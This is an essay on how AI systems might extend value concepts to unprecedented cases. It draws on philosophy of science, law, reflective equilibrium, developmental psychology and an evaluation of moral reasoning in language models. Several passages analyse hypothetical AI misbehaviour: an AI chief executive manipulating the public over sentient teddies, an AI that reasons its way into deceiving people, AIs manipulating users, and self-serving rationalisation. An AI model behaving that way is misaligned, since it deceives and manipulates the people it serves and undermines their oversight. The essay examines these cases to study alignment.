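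Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a word keeps its meaning when a theory changes. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, discusses Thomas Kuhn's argument that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass" refer to different things, since Newton's is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. Norton replies that whether the referent changes depends on how many things the word could refer to. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, one concludes that it holds ten coins, because 10.2 coins isn't an option. When the possible referents are this sparse, a word can keep its referent despite large errors in the theory. When they are dense, like the numbers on a line, even the slightest change in the description picks out a different referent.

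This distinction is useful for value concepts. If "happiness" could mean only a few things, even a rough translation would probably pick the right one. But if it could mean any of a continuum of slightly different mental states, small errors in the translation would change the goal. Many features accompany ordinary happiness, which suggests that the possible meanings are fairly close together, though nobody has shown this.

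*How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes a more cautious standard for physics. A term refers successfully if one can specify its referent within the range where the theory is accurate. By that standard, "happy" might well refer successfully when applied to ordinary human lives, but an AI may have to apply it outside that range.

### Conditions for a guaranteed translation

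Recent formal work addresses when a good translation must exist. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a concept as a relation between sentences and the objects that satisfy them. A translation is sound if every object that satisfies the original sentence also satisfies the translated one. By this test, "red" can be translated as the Latin *rubrum* but not as *unum* ("one"). *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses the same idea. But the test needs a set of objects that both concepts already cover. In 1900, "heart has stopped" and "brain has died" picked out practically the same people, so translating one as the other would have passed.

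*A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) points out that a change of representation can preserve some properties of meaning while altering others, and proposes checking each property separately. This would at least detect the problem with the happiness drug if "feels something" were one of the properties checked.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward a related theory of growing awareness in decision theory. Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, a person who learns of new possibilities keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If a person gives rain 60% and sun 40%, then learns of hail and gives it 10%, rain drops to 54% and sun to 36%. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains that awareness can grow by refinement, which divides old possibilities more finely, or by expansion, which adds new ones. Armstrong's formalism has the same two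 cases. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) lists among the theory's key axioms that a person's attitudes to risk don't change as awareness grows. That may be reasonable for an investor who hears of a new asset, but it assumes stability in values, and the hardest problem in concept extrapolation concerns values.

The strongest result so far is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses to explain the connection between the two parts. She has this guarantee exactly when $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

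- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: one can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. One can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one.

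Redundancy is necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since nothing connects the two parts once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent then has to be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. Conversely, Bob's latent has to contain anything that both parts reveal, because it explains the connection between them.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Under their bound, anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority side by at most about 0.12 bits.

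If Alice is the old model and Bob the new one, the theorem guarantees a mapping like de Blanc's $\phi$, with almost no guesswork. This improves on testing mappings one at a time because it covers models nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts are likely to survive the next theory.

However, natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem requires the agents to agree already on their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it covers Armstrong's refinements better than his corrections. Happiness may roughly qualify in ordinary life if $X_1$ is a person's face and $X_2$ is what they say about their day, since either gives a fair idea of their mood. Redundancy fails once a drug can keep the person smiling while their conversation stays flat. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both smiles on different occasions, a natural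 latent may still exist, but it would be a disposition to smile rather than happiness.

Demski (2025) explains in *Condensation* that Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim, but it deals with descriptions made up of many concepts at once. According to *Research directions in condensation* (2026), if two models both organise the same data well and the concepts within each model are sufficiently distinct, the two models' concepts should match one to one. Even without sufficiently distinct concepts, a small set of concepts in one model should determine each concept in the other.

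The second kind of match resembles the case of mass, where a physicist needs both rest mass and speed to calculate relativistic mass. The same survey calls for less artificial examples, since the simplest one so far concerns the biases of dice. It also describes a difficulty with scenes that have structure at several scales. A model might have one concept for a tree's overall shape and another for a single branch, and it can be hard to keep information about the branch out of the concept of the tree.

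Both theories start from observations that the two agents share. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) gives the example of scientific instrument readings, and argues that agents who agree on these should, under some further assumptions, also come to share many abstract concepts. Everyone can read the same thermometer to find the temperature, but people would first have to agree on what to measure for "person" or "harm", and they often don't.

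## Extending a value concept by moral and conceptual reasoning

People who disagree about what counts as a person or a harm often agree on all the measurable facts, and they settle the dispute, if at all, by argument. On one view, genuine extrapolation consists of this kind of reasoning. An AI in an unprecedented situation would have to reason about how its value concepts apply there, and might arrive at a principle that nobody held before. Better features or a better translation between world models would give it more facts to reason about, but wouldn't determine how the concepts apply.

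### When a rule runs out

The best-known example is a legal rule that bans vehicles from a park, which Hart (1958) discussed in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart thought rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A car is in the core. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024) give a case from the penumbra, in which someone wants to run a rickshaw business across a lawn where vehicles are banned. Earlier rulings counted cars as vehicles but not bicycles or roller skates. The judge knows what a rickshaw is, what the rule says and how others have applied it, but still doesn't know whether a rickshaw counts as a vehicle.

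Looking for features that the earlier cases share can make things worse. Suppose they all involved things that normally travel on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. As the Pomona College notes point out, a judge who treated these features as the test would let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out. The judge would have described the earlier cases correctly without asking what the ban is for.

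Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less certain than it looked. In his counterexample, which Schauer recounts, a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep out a monument. This is a problem for any AI that reasons about a concept only when its classifier is uncertain, because the classifier would be confident that the truck is a vehicle.

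The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a more general problem in 1945, which he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nothing people have said about cats so far determines whether it is a strange cat or a new species.

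Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "tall" precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, but they can't remove open texture in advance because they don't know where the next doubt will come from. "Mother" was fairly precise until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when something speakers took for granted stops being true, which is very close to Armstrong's account of splintering.

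They say a community can then decide the new case one way or the other, let the word have more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". New terms are often enough to describe the case, but a court that has to give one of two women custody of a child still has to decide what matters about being a mother.

Some people think such questions may already have answers. Many philosophers think that words like "gold" refer to real divisions in nature, so scientists will eventually discover what falls under them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating claims about meaning from claims about what people can know. This distinction matters because if a word already has a correct application that people can't see, a better feature might reveal it. That is plausible for "gold", but it is much harder to believe that scientists could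 discover whether a war memorial violates a park rule.

### Reasoning in both directions

If the facts and the rule don't settle a case, people need a non-arbitrary way to argue about it. Nelson Goodman described one in the 1950s for rules of inference. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls later applied the idea to justice and called it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

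Reflective equilibrium starts with considered judgments, the judgments a person makes when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgments, and revises both until they agree.

Suppose someone is sure it's wrong to kick a dog for fun but sees nothing wrong with eating pork from a factory farm. The principle "cruelty to humans is wrong" doesn't explain her judgment about the dog. "It is wrong to cause serious suffering for a minor benefit" does, but it also seems to imply that eating the pork is wrong. She could make the principle fit everything she believes by adding an exception for farmed animals. But she can't think of any reason why suffering should matter less to a pig because it is farmed, so she drops the exception and stops eating pork. Her principle now also applies to beings she has never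 considered, such as teddy bears grown from human brain tissue, if they can suffer.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, people only match principles to their initial judgments, with minor corrections. Rawls wanted a wide version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Ideally they would consider "all possible descriptions to which one might plausibly conform one's judgments", though he doubted anyone could.

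A course handout from Harvard University quotes two further remarks by Rawls that show how much this differs from fitting a classifier. He says that no judgment, at any level of generality, is immune to revision, and that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them, even if those principles fit perfectly. A slaveholder who found that his judgments followed exactly from "my own interests come first" would have a good reason to change them. Diverse-hypothesis methods cannot revise labels in this way, because every head has to fit them.

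### Legal equality

Armstrong's account of legal equality on AXRP shows how reasoning can produce a new concept. He thinks people have innate feelings about equality, but that these depend heavily on the situation and conflict with one another. Changing how a story is told can make almost any behaviour look like the fair one. Legal equality is far simpler than the feelings it came from. It keeps some of them, sets others aside, and allows a great deal of inequality in wealth and status.

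Armstrong stresses that people built the concept of equality out of "very incoherent things", rather than recovering it from pieces of it already present in the minds of early humans. The result was "something that didn't exist before". If people threw it away and started again from the same feelings, they might build a different concept of equality and organise society around that.

He also sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote that phrase didn't intend that result. In 1848, campaigners at Seneca Falls in New York rewrote it as "all men and women are created equal". They kept the principle and rejected the established judgment that women shouldn't vote. A learner trained on the political judgments of 1776 and required to fit them all could not have done this, because it would have correctly learned that "men" did not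 include women.

This line of development may look straighter than it was, because people who already believe in votes for women are looking back along it. The same phrase could have been extended in other ways, and Armstrong says that concepts can also extrapolate badly. He also suggests that extending human rights has been relatively easy for the practical reason that the boundary between humans and other animals is fairly clear. The fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, with somewhat different abilities and values, people would have had to decide whether to widen the boundary to include them, and some rights might have made little sense for them.

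### The teddies

Armstrong wrote the thought experiment *Beyond the human training distribution* so that readers would not have a ready answer. In it, an AI chief executive trained to maximise its company's share value starts making partly sentient teddy bears from cloned human brain tissue. It gives prototypes to shareholders at their annual meeting, having planned everything that happens next. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts very well.

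Armstrong hasn't reached a verdict on the teddies, but he describes how he is trying to reach one. He compares them to pets, which people keep although they are less sentient than humans. He also considers the ethics of using human tissue, the resemblance to a master and a servant, and whether the episode is the top of a slippery slope or a useful early warning. Each comparison involves a different principle. The AI's conduct is also a problem because it manipulated people without breaking any law.

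He admits that the result may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and how one heard the story. Someone who thinks of pets first may ask whether the teddies are well treated, while someone who thinks of servants first may ask whether anyone should own them at all. This weakness is well documented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

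Armstrong defends human extrapolations on the grounds that, though contingent, they seldom fail disastrously. People rarely conclude, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is moral. He adds that people are more likely than AIs to extrapolate into active evil, while AIs are more likely to become lethally indifferent. Seldom failing disastrously is a modest standard, but a superintelligence couldn't avoid the problem by refusing to make teddies. It might foresee that an employee of an ordinary company would spend her salary on making them, and it would have to decide whether preventing this was worthwhile.

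### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that AI systems will have to do a lot of this kind of reasoning. He points out that philosophers often take a concept people learned from ordinary cases and work out how it applies to strange ones. For instance, they proposed that knowledge is justified true belief, then tested this on cases where a justified belief is true only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. Carlsmith compares the ordinary cases to training data and the strange ones to data from outside the training distribution.

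He thinks an AI needs both the capability and the disposition to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this philosophy "human-like" because he isn't sure that there is always a correct answer. For example, even people who start with the same values could refine them differently and reach different verdicts on whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. They may still want an AI to refine those values in their way, although they couldn't say exactly what that way is. Teaching an AI to do this might be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

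Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to get the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know very well how humans would extend their ethics. He worries more about the disposition, which may be unusually hard to train because ethics provides no empirical feedback. One can grade a forecaster on what later happened, but observing which moral views people come to agree on doesn't show that those views are right.

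He doesn't think that every philosophical mistake would be a catastrophe. An AI needs no subtle analysis to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. A concept also only has to withstand as much pressure as the AI puts on it, so an AI that acts honestly is less likely to end up with a bizarre idea of honesty than one that tries to maximise honesty. And he thinks edge cases often matter less because of the features that make them edge cases. For example, if someone values life, it isn't very important whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer counts as alive.

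This last point is weaker for the teddies, which are an edge case partly because nobody knows whether they suffer. But if they do, our ignorance doesn't make it less bad for them.

Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AIs must extend well is manipulation. He thinks that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that philosophers don't understand well where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it's less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. An AI that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser would constantly face choices that no human has had to make.

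Often the AI couldn't just ask people. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might not be enough time. The AI might also know that people would give opposite answers depending on how it worded the question, so its choice of wording would decide the answer. Byrnes's worry about leading questions is similar, but Carlsmith's version is worse because there may be no neutral wording.

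He would leave some difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until people have trustworthy AIs to help with them. Questions about manipulation can't wait, because those AIs could already manipulate the people they were helping. For now, he recommends collecting good examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, which academic papers rarely contain. He also wants researchers to study what happens when AIs reflect on their values, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting.

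### Are principles just another list?

A defender of diverse-hypothesis methods could say that someone who weighs principles is also selecting, only from a longer list. This is technically true, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words, including many principles that nobody has thought of yet. But nobody can search a list that long, and people find new principles mostly by arguing about old ones. For example, an objection to utilitarianism leads someone to propose a variant, which attracts new objections that lead to further variants.

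A more important difference is that moral reasoning can change the judgments as well as the principle. Suppose a person starts with ten judgments. One principle fits all ten but needs four exceptions, while another fits nine and needs none. One simple way to compare them is by the cost

$$g + c\,e$$

where $g$ is the number of judgments the person would have to give up, $e$ is the number of exceptions, and $c$ says how many judgments it is worth giving up to avoid one exception. The first principle costs $4c$ and the second costs 1, so the second is better if $c$ is greater than one quarter. A learner that has to fit every label can only choose the first.

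The ten judgments don't determine $c$, however, which expresses a preference for simple principles. That preference is an inductive bias. People can argue about $c$ too, perhaps by asking whether simple principles have served them well elsewhere, but they will need some other preference to settle that argument. So moral reasoning still needs an inductive bias. Its advantage is that people can state and criticise part of that bias, which they can't easily do with a neural network's bias.

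### Extension or rationalisation

Once judgments can change, a clever reasoner may be able to justify almost anything. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. The majority accepted that the law had to treat people equally. They argued that separation didn't imply that black people were inferior, and that any such meaning existed only because black people chose to see it. In form, this argument extends the concept of equality to a new case, as the Seneca Falls campaigners did.

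The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a condition that helps to tell the two apart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint. A background theory that is supposed to support a principle must rest on something other than the judgments the principle was meant to justify. The claim that separation was harmless fails this test badly. People had little reason to believe it apart from a wish to keep the carriages separate, and Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that everyone knew the law's real purpose was to keep black people out of white people's carriages.

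An AI chief executive could fail in the same way if it adopted a theory of consciousness because its plan needed one on which teddies can't suffer. Its engineers could check whether it had evidence for the theory before it had the plan. They could also give it the analogies in a different order, or ask for a verdict on a case in which the same theory would cost the company money. Rawls's requirement that people who judge shouldn't stand to gain already counts against an AI whose training rewards it for shareholder value.

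Such checks can expose a bad argument, but an argument that passes them may still be bad. Someone who begins with a firm enough commitment to random killing might keep it throughout the procedure, and Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria by different routes. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts committed to honesty, reflects, decides that other values outweigh it and begins to deceive people. Its reasoning might pass the independence test. People can guard against this by letting an AI argue for any conclusion but not act on a surprising one until others have examined the argument. This is slower and gives up some of the benefit of having an AI that reasons well.

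### Imitating people or improving on them

A system trained on human judgments may learn only to predict them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics.

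They therefore tested language models on the steps of moral reasoning, such as finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, drawing a conclusion and noticing what else one would need to know. They gave six models twelve short moral dilemmas from published research and compared the answers with the best of several written by ordinary people. The 590 assessors saw two answers at a time and chose the better one. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any question. When the question was about finding the relevant features, the results imply that assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53%.

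Published dilemmas make the morally relevant features easier to find because they leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal". The models may also have seen them in training. So Kilov and colleagues made twelve new dilemmas from an unpublished collection of stories, removed the morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the human answers, at about 45% and 47%. The other three models did about as well as people. All six could still connect reasons to the features they had found and draw a clear conclusion.

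This suggests that some models depended on cues in familiar dilemmas, but it isn't strong evidence about what AI can do now. The differences are moderate, and all six models are long out of date. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new dilemmas, which might have favoured it. Although the models hadn't seen these dilemmas, they were everyday problems between people, far closer to a new arrangement of familiar features than to brain-tissue teddies or Armstrong's engineered slaves.

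The 586 assessors judged the philosophers' answers to the new dilemmas to be no better than those of ordinary people. Philosophical training may not help with everyday problems. But the assessors weren't philosophers, and they may not have recognised better reasoning. On average, 73% of the assessors in a comparison agreed on the better answer, whereas random choices would give about 64% with the same number of assessors. If people like these had to train an AI to reason better than humans do, they might reward answers that merely sounded good.

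In mathematics, a student can surpass a teacher because anyone can check a proof. Ethics has no equivalent check, but some improvements in moral reasoning don't depend on knowing the right answer. An AI could consider more cases and principles than a person can, give the same verdict regardless of the order of the analogies, and notice when a principle conflicts with something its user said last week. Carlsmith also hopes to use people's frequent ability to evaluate reasoning they couldn't have produced. For example, most people in 1776 wouldn't have come up with the argument for votes for women, but it might have persuaded some of them.

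*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that developers already use something like wide reflective equilibrium. They start with messy judgments, filter them, propose principles to organise them, test the results and repeat. The paper focuses on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to assess its own answers against written principles, and recommends wide reflective equilibrium as a guide for improving such methods. The resemblance is strongest when developers rewrite the principles after seeing their effects. A model that only learns to apply the principles does half of the procedure. To do the rest, it would need a way to propose changes to them. Its developers would then have to distinguish good proposals from merely persuasive ones, which could be very difficult if the model can predict their reactions.

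## Whether extending a concept differs in kind from selecting a hypothesis

Critics of diverse-hypothesis methods distinguish selecting among existing features from extending a concept. The two would not differ in kind if extending a concept always meant selecting from a longer list. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument in 1975 that implies roughly this, and also implies that nobody has ever learned a basic concept.

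### Fodor's argument

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives the argument in a version by the philosopher Georges Rey. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has, or in logical combinations of them.
3. Most concepts that a single simple word expresses, such as "dog" or "cancer", aren't logical combinations of other concepts.
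4. So to learn "dog", a learner would have to confirm a hypothesis that already contains the concept of a dog. Nobody can do that, and the concept must be innate.

On this argument, a person can learn "purple hat" because it combines two familiar concepts. But attempts to define "dog" tend to fail, since a dog with three legs that never barks is still a dog. Carey estimates that English has over 500,000 simple words, so the conclusion applies to an enormous number of concepts that babies show no sign of having.

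Hardly anyone believes that people are born with the concept of a carburettor, but it is hard to say which premise is false. If all the premises are true, it makes no sense for critics to ask an AI to acquire a basic feature it didn't start with, and people can't do this either.

### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a Harvard psychologist who studies how children acquire concepts, denies the first two premises. Her simplest counterexample is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. The part of the sky that marks north changes over thousands of years, so evolution couldn't give buntings a fixed picture of it. Nestlings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium where the sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that one. A bunting learns where north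 is without comparing candidates or defining north in terms of anything simpler.

Carey thinks people have a comparable mechanism for kinds of object. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form the concept "animal of the same kind as that one". They assume that some underlying cause makes kangaroos what they are, but can revise everything else about the concept, including whether the animal belongs to a new kind at all, since it might have been a mutant raccoon. Armstrong's proposal to point at all the humans now alive and have an AI extend the concept from there relies on a similar assumption. Pointing works well for kangaroos because their shared biology settles most doubtful cases, but happiness and harm may have no comparable underlying cause.

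Her main example is number, where evolution has not prepared a place for the new concept. Infants have a sense of quantity too imprecise to distinguish ten from eleven, and they can keep track of up to three separate objects. Slightly older children understand words like "a" and "some". These abilities are not enough to represent exactly seven.

American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but they take another year and a half to two years to learn how counting relates to quantity. They learn the meaning of "one" first, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and perhaps "four". A child who has learned only "one" and "two" will hand over one or two toys correctly but grab a handful when asked for three. At about three and a half, children suddenly grasp how the whole list of number words works.

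Carey (2004) had already proposed a process called bootstrapping to explain how such a change is possible. In the case of number, it has these steps:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list that means no more than "a, b, c, d".
2. Separately, the child connects the first few words with remembered models of small sets. "Two" applies to any set that pairs off exactly with a model of two things.
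3. While counting three objects, the child notices that the last word of the count is also the word for a set of that size.
4. The child lines up the two structures, so that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object.
5. The child infers that this holds for the rest of the words in the list.

Afterwards "seven" means exactly seven, although the child never defined it using concepts that infants have. Part of its meaning comes from its place in the list. Carey concludes that "seven" is a new basic concept, and that the child can now think thoughts they could not think before.

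Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, objects that bootstrapping presupposes the abilities it is meant to explain. A child has to understand the analogy between words and sets to draw it, and has to be able to express a hypothesis to confirm it. Rey distinguishes what a mind's concepts could express in principle from what the mind can use in thought. He grants that learning increases what the mind can use, but says Fodor's argument was about what its concepts could express.

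The psychologist Lance Rips and two colleagues made a related objection about arithmetic. What a child knows about the first few numbers also fits a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. If children never consider such a system, they seem to know already what numbers are like. (At least one child has believed something of the sort. The child told an interviewer that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero.)

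Carey replies that Rey's sense of having a concept is empty. If having a concept only means being able to come to use it, then everyone is born with "quark" and "democracy", and even opponents of innate ideas would have no reason to deny it. She agrees that something must keep children from drawing endless strange conclusions, but thinks it is psychologists' job to find out what.

### What a system could express and what it has formed

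Carey and Rey are partly arguing about two different collections of concepts, which Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, calls the latent and explicit hypothesis spaces. The latent space contains every hypothesis that a system can represent, while the explicit space contains only those it has actually formed and can compare with one another.

Her analogy is an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. It could produce *The Tempest* but not a painting by Vermeer or a poem in Russian. The latent space corresponds to everything the typewriter could produce, and the explicit space corresponds to the pages typed so far. People can read, edit or burn only the typed pages.

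Perfors argues that learning can never add anything to the latent space. If a rule explains how a new hypothesis gets in, that rule defines a larger space of everything it could ever add, and the learner had that space from the start. Otherwise, hypotheses would have to appear for no reason. This argument applies to brains and neural networks as much as to models whose designers list the hypotheses explicitly. She therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". All concepts are innate in the sense that the brain can represent them, but a person may still have to learn them before using them.

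Her argument is convincing, but it makes the latent space less interesting than it sounds. Replacing the English typewriter with a Russian one would make very different documents possible. We can always describe both typewriters as one machine with a larger latent space, but that doesn't help someone who has only the English one. An AI that can build a new sensor or ask a physicist a question is in a similar position. Its latent space includes whatever it could represent after doing those things, and the practical question is whether it will ever do them.

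*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) uses a computer model to show how a learner could get from one space to the other. The model starts with a small set of basic operations: recognising sets of one, two or three objects, removing an object from a set, a few logical operations, moving along a memorised list of number words, and letting a rule refer to itself. Any combination of these that turns a set into a number word is a hypothesis, so the latent space is infinite. No single operation adds one to a number or makes the count start again.

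The model then received simulated examples of sets paired with number words, in roughly the proportions that young children hear. It preferred short rules that fitted the examples, with an extra penalty for rules that refer to themselves. At first the best rule covered only "one", then "two" as well, then "three". Eventually the model switched to a rule that works for every word in the list:

- If the set has one object, answer "one".
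- Otherwise, remove an object, apply this same rule to the rest, and answer with the next word in the list.

For three objects, the rule removes two, reaches "one", and then moves forward two words to "three". After 200 examples, the simplest version of this rule had a probability of about 39%, while a rule that covered only the first three words had less than 0.001%.

Rules that start again after five or ten are also in the latent space. The model gave them a low probability because they are longer and wrong about larger sets. When Piantadosi and colleagues supplied examples from a system that restarts after five, the model learned that system instead. The correct rule was already in the latent space, but it was so complex that they had to adjust the random search, which had worked for ordinary counting, to propose certain kinds of self-referring rule more often.

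Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that learning concepts by testing hypotheses need not be circular. Fodor might ask how a search can propose a rule that the learner doesn't already have. A random search might do this by combining pieces without needing the result in advance. For example, a typist who presses keys at random may produce a sentence they couldn't have thought of, and then recognise that it is good.

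Carey accepts that children could in principle learn to count by combining concepts, but she doubts that they do. The model started with about fifteen operations that its designers chose because they were useful for counting. A child knows far more than that, and nobody tells the child which parts matter. If the designers had included everything a child knows, there would have been vastly more combinations. Even with its short list, the model considered over 11,000 hypotheses, which Carey finds unrealistic.

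She also describes a learner that the model doesn't fit. Alex, an African grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg for over 30 years, could say how many objects were in sets of up to six. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8 without showing him sets of seven or eight. Then she taught him that 7 is bigger than 6 and that 8 is bigger than 7. The first time he had to say how many objects were in a set of seven, he got it right. When asked to pick out the set of seven or eight from several sets, he was right 11 times out of 12.

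Carey calls Alex's inference "wildly unwarranted", since 7 could have meant any number above six. But it was sensible, because the numerals he already knew went up in steps of one. He had formed the right candidate without seeing an example of it or getting feedback on his answers, and he preferred it because of his history with smaller numbers.

Because the two spaces are distinct, Armstrong and his critics can both be partly right. The critics are right that DivDis can't find a rule that its network has no capacity to represent. But parliaments and philosophers can't find rules they have no capacity to represent either, so this can't be what is wrong with DivDis in particular. Armstrong is right that forming a candidate rule is a real achievement even when the rule was in the latent space from the start. On Waterbirds, for example, the bird rule was in the latent space of the ordinary networks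 that missed it.

The critics can still object that these methods form very few candidates and that the unlabelled data largely determine which ones they form. Perfors suggests comparing learners by the size of their latent space and by how strongly they prefer some hypotheses to others. For value concepts, we would also want to know which hypotheses a learner forms in the time available.

### A direction in which the data never vary

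A learner that has formed several candidates may have to apply them where its data provide no direct guidance. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a precise description of this situation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers someone who knows the value of a function at a number of points $x_i$ and wants to estimate it at a new point $x$. One can try to write the new point as a weighted sum of the old ones:

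$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If this works with all the weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, estimating the value is interpolation. If it works only when some weights are outside that range, it is extrapolation. If no weights work, Ord calls it hyperpolation. For points along a straight line on a sheet of paper, interpolation covers the line between the points, extrapolation covers the rest of the line, and hyperpolation covers the rest of the sheet.

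It may seem impossible to say anything useful about the rest of the sheet, but Ord has a good example. Suppose that scientists measure heights along a line and find that they follow the curve

$$f(x) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$$

The number 400 looks arbitrary. It stops being arbitrary if the line runs through a surface at $y = 20$, because then $400 = y^2$ and the whole surface could be

$$f(x, y) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

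This is a pattern of circular ripples whose height depends only on the distance from the centre. The curve is what you would see where ripples from a dropped stone meet the straight wall of a pool.

A surface that copies the curve at every value of $y$ fits the measurements equally well. At the centre of the sheet, where $x$ and $y$ are both zero, the ripple has a height of 1 and the copied curve about 0.41, but no measurement along the line could distinguish them. Ord prefers the ripple because it is simpler than the slice through it, though he says a definitive answer would need a full theory of mathematical simplicity. He suspects that when the whole is not simpler than the slice, there may be no better guess than to copy the slice.

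People can make this kind of inference, which Lucas and colleagues called "superspace extrapolation" in a 2012 experiment that Ord cites. By Ord's account, people's answers were compatible with a Bayesian learner that chooses among mathematically simple functions. He also points out that such a learner follows the same procedure in all three cases. It starts with a probability for each function, adjusts the probabilities to fit the data, and then works out what the remaining functions imply about the new point. So although hyperpolation is a distinct kind of problem, it can be solved with the same kind of reasoning as the other two.

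The unprecedented situations that critics worry about are mostly cases of hyperpolation. More surprisingly, the smiling face marked SAD is one too. If we code a smile as 1 and no smile as 0, and the word HAPPY as 1 and SAD as 0, the labelled images are all at $(1, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$. A smiling face marked SAD is at $(1, 0)$, which is not on the line through those two points.

A cheerful humanoid robot is also off the line, but in a third coordinate that records whether the subject is human. The two cases differ because the unlabelled HappyFaces images include some that are off the line in the first way but none that are off it in the third coordinate. This supports Armstrong's view that there is a continuum, at least as far as the labels are concerned. It also supports the critics' point that much depends on the unlabelled images.

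Whether a new example counts as extrapolation depends on the coordinates used to describe it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that as the number of dimensions grows, new examples almost never lie between the old ones unless the number of examples grows exponentially. An image has thousands of pixels, so nearly every new photograph of a cow falls outside the region that the earlier ones enclose, but this seldom matters for recognising cows. Judging whether a case is new in an important way requires coordinates that describe important properties, such as whether the subject is human.

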